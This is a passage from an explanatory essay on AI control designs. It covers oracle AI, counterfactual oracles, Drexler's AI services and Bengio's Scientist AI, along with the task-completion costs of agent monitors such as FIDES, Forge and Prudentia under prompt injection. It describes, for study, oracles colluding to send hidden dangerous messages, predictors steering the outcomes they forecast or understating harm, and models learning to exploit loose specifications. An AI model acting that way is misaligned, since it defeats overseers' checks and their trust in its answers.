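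Several short answers can combine into a longer, dangerous message. Suppose people are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which requires 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. This works if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. If they can judge only the combined answer, the two oracles could together produce a dangerous message that neither could send alone. A single oracle could do the same over several questions, so its reward must depend only on the current answer.

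Giving a short answer can also make it true. If an oracle predicts which share will rise most this week, investors may buy it and push up its price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which revealing the answer doesn't change which answer is best.

For some useful questions, such as which research project to fund, there is no obvious way to score the answer. One suggestion is to fund both the model's choice and a project drawn at random, then reward the model according to how much better its choice turns out than the random one.

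### Drawing an answer at random

Choosing at random among several systems' proposals can also reduce a model's influence. Suppose eight independent systems, one of them biased, each propose an acceptable answer for every decision, and software picks one at random. A scheme that needs the biased system's answer ten times in a row will succeed about once in a billion attempts. But if one bad answer is enough to do the damage, there is a 74% chance that at least one of ten decisions will use the biased system's answer.

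The eight answers must also be independent. Drawing at random from eight answers by the same model does little to limit its influence if all eight share a bias, and separately developed models may share one too. Random selection also usually means giving up the best of the eight answers. If ordinary software could list all 1,024 acceptable rotas, it could draw one at random and leave the model no influence over the choice, but the ward would then have little need for the model.

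### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

The *counterfactual oracle*, Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, removes the reward for influencing people. Occasionally, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits to see what happens, and automatically rewards the oracle according to how accurate the answer was. The rest of the time, people read the answer and can act on it, but the oracle gets no reward. If the reward falls with the square of the error, the best forecast of a quantity F is

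the expected value of F, given that nobody reads the forecast.

The researchers demonstrated this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a published forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if its published forecast was 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

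Removing the incentive means accepting those errors. A network rewarded for accurate published forecasts would learn to forecast 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That forecast would be exactly right, and it would have raised the company's profit by 75%.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) confirms the reasoning with a diagram of causes and effects. The oracle's reward doesn't depend on what happens in the world where people read its answer, so the oracle has no incentive to change that world. In a variant from *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), the hidden answers exist only in the world model the system plans with, so nobody has to hide real ones.

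Armstrong and O'Rourke's design assumes that the automatic scoring can't be manipulated. It also works only for questions with a measurable result. For example, to learn whether a treatment works, doctors must test it when the oracle's answer is hidden. They also mustn't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might then predict what happens after they read the second one's answer.

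Unlike the fixed list, this design allows long answers. The oracle may still have many bits of choice among answers that would score equally well, but using them to steer people would not raise its score.

### Tasks with an end

Eric Drexler questioned whether advanced AI needs to be a single agent with goals. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed *comprehensive AI services*, in which many specialized systems together do what people expect of a general intelligence. Sotala (2020) defines a service as a system that delivers "bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". A superhuman translator would count as a service, even though translating well requires knowing a great deal about the world.

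In his slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler argues that research and development consists of tasks, which AI can automate. In his account, automating them makes it faster to build new AI systems, and eventually there is a service for everything, including developing new services. Agents are then one optional product among many.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, an AI service may output whatever its task calls for, and people or other services act on it. A long translation has countless acceptable wordings, so this approach doesn't limit how many bits of choice the model has. The safety argument instead depends on the assumptions that each service works only towards its current task and that combining services doesn't create a system with lasting goals of its own. However, people can connect services into something that behaves much like an agent, and they face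 economic pressure to do so. Drexler revisited the report four years later and thought its general picture fitted reality quite well, although language models had developed in ways he had not expected.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants to build a system that predicts events without trying to influence them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed this "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) as a research tool and as a safeguard that estimates the harm from other systems' actions. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is developing it.

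The Predictor, the central part of LawZero's Scientist AI, receives a statement and outputs the probability that it is true. In an example from *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030, and the output is 0.05. Ordinary code called the scaffold decides whether to release this probability, and people or other software act on it.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed safety argument so far. The argument starts with the training data, where most human writing is recorded as a claim that someone made. The Predictor estimates separately whether the claim is true. This is meant to let the Predictor explain what people write, including their goals and lies, without learning to imitate it.

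This alone doesn't stop a Predictor from making its own forecasts come true. As LawZero points out, a footballer who plays for Brazil could forecast the World Cup accurately by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that training never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. The Predictor learns only from a fixed set of data, and developers may not choose between versions by how well those versions performed after release.

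A Predictor that only publishes forecasts can still influence what happens. In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step. The Predictor publishes the chance of an upward move, and any figure it publishes from 25% to 75% becomes the true chance. If it publishes 75% whenever the number is below 100 and 25% whenever it is above, the number will climb to about 100 and stay near it. Every forecast is accurate, so a check on accuracy would find nothing wrong.

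A Predictor indifferent to the effects of its answers would have to treat mirror-image futures alike. In this example, that means

forecast at −z = 100% − forecast at z.

It must therefore publish 50% when the number is 0, and any pull towards 100 on one side must come with an equal pull towards −100 on the other. This rules out steering the number to 100 from every starting point, but steering it to 0 is still possible because 0 is its own mirror image.

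Bengio and colleagues require only that the training process not favour either side, which they acknowledge is hard to test from the outside. They don't expect every trained Predictor to have this symmetry exactly. When several forecasts would each come true if made, the scaffold chooses between them by written criteria that people can inspect.

### Can the Predictor judge its own answers?

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold has the Predictor estimate the probability of harm with and without the release. LawZero's example is a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, releasing it would multiply the odds of harm by about 42. If the increase exceeds a set threshold, the scaffold returns "noprediction"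 instead of a number.

The same Predictor gives the answer and judges whether it is safe to release, so the two roles are not really separate. A dishonest Predictor could underestimate the harm from its own answers. The safety argument therefore depends on training rarely producing such a Predictor, which Bengio and colleagues express as

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

If all possible Predictors are grouped by how well they score in training, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training begins. C is the factor by which training could increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion, the limit would be 100%, so the formula would guarantee nothing.

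The paper argues that R should be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. If a harmful plan needed the Predictor to underestimate the danger in 20 separate answers, and each underestimate had an independent one-in-ten chance, all 20 would occur with probability 10⁻²⁰. Real errors often share a cause, so this calculation illustrates the argument but doesn't estimate the actual risk. C should also be small because training doesn't reward harmful effects, though it could still favour dangerous Predictors by accident. The paper doesn't measure either value, and its method for separating claims from facts has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm yet.

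*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* expects the design to run into the same alignment failures as agents. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that its safety argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents built on top of the Predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends surrounding the Predictor with independent verification and other controls.

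The argument also doesn't show that the Predictor reveals everything it has learned. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio accepted that such a system might withhold knowledge but argued that it wouldn't lie. Withholding can also be harmful when the system is used as a safeguard, since people may need a warning that the Predictor could have given.

According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and their first use will be to block harmful actions by models such as Claude and Gemini. The Predictor would then help decide which actions to allow, and the scaffold would reduce each of its estimates to one bit, allow or block.

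## What does the pattern cost in capability?

A decider can make a system less capable in five ways, and a design that lowers one of these costs often raises another.

| Cost | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|
| Good proposals rejected | Share of harmless proposals blocked, or the fall in completed tasks, when nobody is attacking |
| Extra computation and delay | Tokens, money or seconds per task, compared with the same model without the decider |
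| Writing specifications | Hours of work, or lines of specification per program |
| Human time | Number of times a person has to step in |
| Tasks for which nobody can state what success is | Rarely measured |

### Rejections and delay

*The Price of Safety* (2026), a study of defences for agents' stored memories, measures false rejections in a test where nothing is malicious, so every block is a mistake. It calculates the rate by dividing the number of blocks by the number of items the defence examined. It measures the loss of correct answers separately, because a mistaken block does no harm if the agent didn't need the blocked memory.

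Blocking some of a model's actions can even help it complete more tasks. In the tests by Aljumaily and colleagues, the small Qwen2.5-1.5B completed 50% of ordinary tasks without a monitor and 71% with the strictest one, which blocked unauthorized calls that the model made by mistake. The larger Qwen2.5-7B made no such mistakes and completed 99% either way. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) gave three stronger models a monitor called Forge that enforced an airline's customer-service rules. Average success rose from 75% to 82%, though one of the three models did slightly worse. These tasks require following the airline's rules, so a refusal often helps the agent find the right answer. Rules against data theft help less in this way.

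Checking the rules takes almost no time. With 32 agents running at once, Forge typically answered in 0.7 milliseconds. Most of the delay comes from what the model does after a refusal. On the AgentDojo benchmark, an average run took 5.9 seconds without Forge, 7.7 seconds with one set of rules and 10.2 seconds with a stricter set.

### The labour of writing specifications

Proofs used to be a large part of the work in verified software. seL4, the core of an operating system, has 7,500 lines of verified C code and 200,000 lines of handwritten proof. According to Trustworthy Systems, which developed it, the project took about 25 person-years, including design and research.

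Models have made proofs much faster to write. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes a proof about one stage of a compiler that took about 96 hours of model-assisted work, while experts had spent several months on a comparable proof by hand. The comparison somewhat overstates the model's contribution, because the model followed a known proof strategy and nobody recorded how many hours people spent guiding it.

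In *Djinnlang* (2026), people write or review only a specification, and a model writes the code and a proof that Dafny checks. From an 81-line specification of a compression program, Claude Fable 5.1 produced 448 lines of code and 2,339 lines of proof in 6.3 hours, for about $236. GPT-6 Astra finished in 23 minutes for about $9, but its verified program crashed on all three test files because it ran out of stack memory, which the specification didn't limit. After a round of optimization the program worked, but it took 26 seconds to compress a text file that Claude's version compressed in 0.6 seconds.

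Most of the remaining work is then in the specification. Even before models wrote proofs, writing a precise specification often took more effort than verifying the program, as *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* notes. Models can also draft specifications, as they did for the three in the Djinnlang team's tests, but the team still had to check them carefully.

### Tasks that nobody can specify

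Benchmarks leave out tasks for which nobody can state what success is, because every benchmark task comes with a way to score it. Researchers can more easily count a related group of tasks, those in which the agent has to read something to determine what to do. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) surveys 41 defences and finds that most can't support such tasks. Ten of the 41 rely on users to express what they want through specific actions, which makes more tasks possible but takes users' time.

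### How much FIDES loses

FIDES, Microsoft's data-labelling system, shows how several of these costs combine. Costa and colleagues measured the share of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent | FIDES, checks off | FIDES, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75% | 64% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 50% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 65% | 53% |
| Workplace chat | 93% | 64% | 48% |

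Over all 97 tasks, this works out to roughly 82%, 61% and 52%, a total loss of 30 percentage points. About two-thirds of the loss occurred even with the checks off. GPT-4o sometimes confused the variable names that stand in for hidden data, or made unnecessary calls. The checks would have blocked some of these tasks anyway. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent.

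The loss also depends on which rules the system enforces. Palumbo and colleagues used Forge to run two policies on the same GPT-4o agent. Under FIDES's policy, which blocks consequential actions once the agent has read untrusted content, the agent completed 33% of the tasks. Under a policy that instead checks whether the user asked for each action and where its target came from, the agent completed 63%. Fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded under either policy. Without Forge, the agent completed 84% of the tasks, but 14% of attacks succeeded. Much of the loss therefore came from one strict rule, although the more permissive policy requires someone to write rules about individual actions.

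### Counting how often a person steps in

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), also from Microsoft, objects to how researchers usually report this loss. It cites a fall of up to 30% in completed tasks for defences like FIDES, but points out that the undefended agent used for comparison acts without asking anyone, while many real agents ask a person before every consequential action. Rules can reduce the number of approvals needed, because a person has to approve only the actions that the rules don't already allow.

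They propose two measures. Let vᵢ be the number of approvals an agent needs on task i.

- *HITL load* (for "human in the loop") is the sum of vᵢ over all the tasks that the agent completes.
- *TCR@k* (for "task completion rate") is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with vᵢ ≤ k.

TCR@0 is the share of tasks an agent completes without any approvals, and TCR@∞ is the share it completes with as many approvals as it needs. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier studies compared the TCR@0 of defended agents with the TCR@∞ of undefended ones.

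The researchers ran four agents on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, five times each and without attacks. No real people took part, so they counted the actions that would have needed approval and assumed a person would have approved them.

- The basic agent needs approval for every consequential action.
- The basic agent with rules needs approval only for actions that break FIDES's policies.
- FIDES also hides untrusted data.
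- Prudentia, the team's new agent, builds on FIDES. It knows the policies and plans around them, and it can ask the user to trust a piece of data instead of approving each action that depends on it.

Suppose an email lists ten tasks, each requiring a consequential action. An agent that reads the email and asks about each action needs ten approvals. Prudentia can ask the user once whether to trust the email.

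| Model | Agent | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Tasks completed with none | Total approvals (HITL load) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Basic | 72% | 28% | 59 |
| GPT-4o | Basic with rules | 72% | 38% | 39 |
| GPT-4o | FIDES | 56% | 50% | 8 |
| GPT-4o | Prudentia | 61% | 43% | 24 |
| GPT-5 | Basic | 72% | 35% | 52 |
| GPT-5 | Basic with rules | 72% | 43% | 40 |
| GPT-5 | FIDES | 79% | 57% | 41 |
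| GPT-5 | Prudentia | 80% | 73% | 7 |

With GPT-4o, FIDES completes the fewest tasks if approvals are unlimited and the most if nobody is available to approve anything. With GPT-5, FIDES beats the basic agent on both measures, so a stronger model seems to have removed most of the penalty for hiding data. Prudentia does best on every measure with GPT-5.

HITL load counts human approvals only on completed tasks, so it can make a weak agent look good. FIDES's load with GPT-4o is as low as 8 partly because it completed fewer tasks than the basic agent. Most of its advantage remains after adjusting for the number of completed tasks, since it needed about 0.14 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.85 for the basic agent.

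The comparison is also less relevant to people who don't review every action, such as the Claude Code users who skip nearly all approval prompts. Rules save them little effort, and the drawback that matters is the fall in completed tasks. Prudentia's single question is also riskier than an ordinary approval, because if a tired user trusts an email that contains an injected instruction, the system will treat that instruction as trusted too. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would catch attacks, which is optimistic given that testers in Anthropic's trial stopped only 14% of dangerous commands.

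Planning around the rules takes more computation. With GPT-4o, an average banking task cost 0.4 cents for the basic agent with rules, 1.5 cents for FIDES and 3.9 cents for Prudentia. The team had not tried to reduce these costs.

### When do rules pay for themselves?

In its developers' own test, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Suppose a set of rules loses 7 tasks in 100 in the same way, and each completed task is worth V. If p is the chance per task of a harmful action that the rules would prevent, and D is the damage it would do, the rules pay when

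p × D > 0.07V.

The table applies this to two systems, using invented values for V and D.

| | Email assistant | Payment system |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a completed task (V) | $2 | $5 |
| Damage from a harmful action (D) | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| Harm rate above which rules pay, if they lose 7 tasks in 100 | 1 in 7,100 tasks | 1 in 143,000 tasks |
| Harm rate above which rules pay, if they lose 30 tasks in 100 | 1 in 1,700 tasks | 1 in 33,000 tasks |

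The hardest number to estimate is p. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, prompt injections succeeded 19% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with no extra safeguards and 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models. These are rates per attack, so p also depends on how often attacks occur. If one task in 1,000 contains an attack, p is about 1 in 5,300 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1 in 1.1 million for Anthropic's latest models.

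With the more vulnerable model, rules that lose 7 tasks in 100 are just worthwhile for email and clearly worthwhile for payments, while rules that lose 30 in 100 are worthwhile only for payments. With the more resistant model, neither set of rules is worthwhile for either system. But if one bad payment could cost $1 million, the threshold for the milder rules would fall to 1 in 2.9 million tasks, making them worthwhile even with the more resistant model.

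Attackers who adapt to a particular model will succeed more often than they did in the tests, and rules also prevent some of the model's own mistakes, so p may be higher. If a person can finish a rejected task by hand, the loss is the cost of that person's time instead of V. Extra computation matters mainly when each task is worth little. An extra five cents per task, roughly what Prudentia added on travel tasks, would raise the email assistant's threshold by more than a third.

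### Do models that act displace models that advise?

The writer Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two arguments that competition will push people away from AI that only advises.

One is speed. Suppose a person takes a share h of the time a job needs, and the rest of the work becomes s times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the whole job becomes

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

times as fast, which can never exceed 1/h. Suppose a model works for nine minutes and a person reviews the result for one. If the model becomes ten times as fast, the job takes 1.9 minutes, and the person accounts for more than half of it. The incentive to remove the person therefore grows as models improve. People can also make the result worse. In "advanced chess", where people played with computer help, human choices at first improved the play, but eventually many losses came from human errors, including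 clicks on the wrong square.

The other reason is that choosing actions makes a system better at thinking. An AI that can decide which data to study, how long to compute and which tools to use can learn more from the same resources. It can also decline to act when acting doesn't help, so in principle it should do at least as well as an AI that can't act.

Both arguments apply to some systems more than others. The argument about speed applies to people but hardly to a monitor that answers in under a millisecond. The argument about thinking applies to systems that only predict, but a model can choose its own experiments in a sandbox while a checker controls what leaves the sandbox. AlphaProof Nexus works this way when it edits and compiles drafts of a proof. Gwern also accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the shift.

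Adoption in 2026 fits Gwern's prediction best in software development. According to Anthropic's economic research, the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. Anthropic also replaced approval prompts with a classifier as the default in Claude Code, and reports that team and enterprise users of this mode submit about 25% more code changes. These users chose the mode, so some of them may already have been more productive. The classifier also still decides what to approve, only faster than the user did. Better evidence for Gwern is that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode with almost no checks.

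Elsewhere, the evidence is mixed. An Anthropic study described in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* found few agents outside software development. In July, PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reported that all of the wholesale firms, 90% of the retailers and 85% of the construction firms in its survey let agents look things up but not act. Yet 41% of the 1,754 business and government leaders in EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* said their agents could make or approve important business decisions. The two surveys covered different kinds of organization and asked different questions, so both results could be accurate.

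One survey suggests that some companies have become more cautious about AI agents. Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, reports that in July, 75% of surveyed organizations using autonomous agents allowed some changes to live systems without human review or planned to within a year, compared with 56% in August. The share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%. The two groups were separate and self-selected, and the August one had only 140 people, so the size of the change is unreliable. A plausible reason for caution is that 61% of respondents whose organizations test agents before release reported that, in the past year, at least one AI feature had passed its tests and then failed in front of customers.

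Where mistakes are easy to undo, as they often are in code, competition favours firms that decide faster. Many firms still accept the delay from fixed checks in fields where a mistake reaches a customer or moves money.

### How a checker can raise capability

A checker can also let a system do things that would otherwise be too risky or too expensive. For example, the repeated sampling described earlier lets engineers use an unreliable model. This works because, as *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out, nobody needs to trust the model that proposes a proof.

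Checkers also make major changes safer. After Claude wrote a verified program for running code in a small language, the Djinnlang team asked it for a faster version and accepted changes only if the proof still passed. The time to run a billion steps fell from 77 seconds to 18. Without the proof, someone would have had to check more than a thousand new lines of code for errors.

A good specification can help with ordinary programming too. Ma and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 correct formal specifications for the issues in SWE-bench Verified, and the share it resolved rose from 85% to 95%. When the model wrote its own specifications, it did no better than with none, and only 56% of them passed an audit. The correct specifications came from a process that had access to the real fix, though the researchers rejected any that gave the fix away. An ordinary project wouldn't have the fix to work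 from, so the ten-point gain is closer to the benefit of a perfect specification than to what a team can expect today.

A checker can also supply a training signal. The model produces many attempts, the checker marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. People don't have to grade anything, so the number of examples is limited mainly by computing power. This works best in formal mathematics, programming with good tests or specifications, and optimization problems where a program can score each candidate. It works badly for business strategy or prose, where no program can reliably tell good work from bad. Even in programming, a weak check trains the model to pass the check rather than solve the problem, as when Tan's models learned to exploit loose Dafny specifications.

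It is less clear how far skill gained this way carries over to work without a checker. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning and found that most that did well in mathematics had not made similar gains elsewhere. The training method seemed to matter. When the team trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, the gains from reinforcement learning carried over well to other subjects, while training on written solutions often damaged other abilities. The models were fairly small, and the other subjects also had scoring rules, so the study is only indirect evidence about work that nobody can score.

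METR's study of code review comes closer to that kind of work. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the models' patches that passed the tests, so the models were clearly better at passing tests than at writing code that maintainers would accept.
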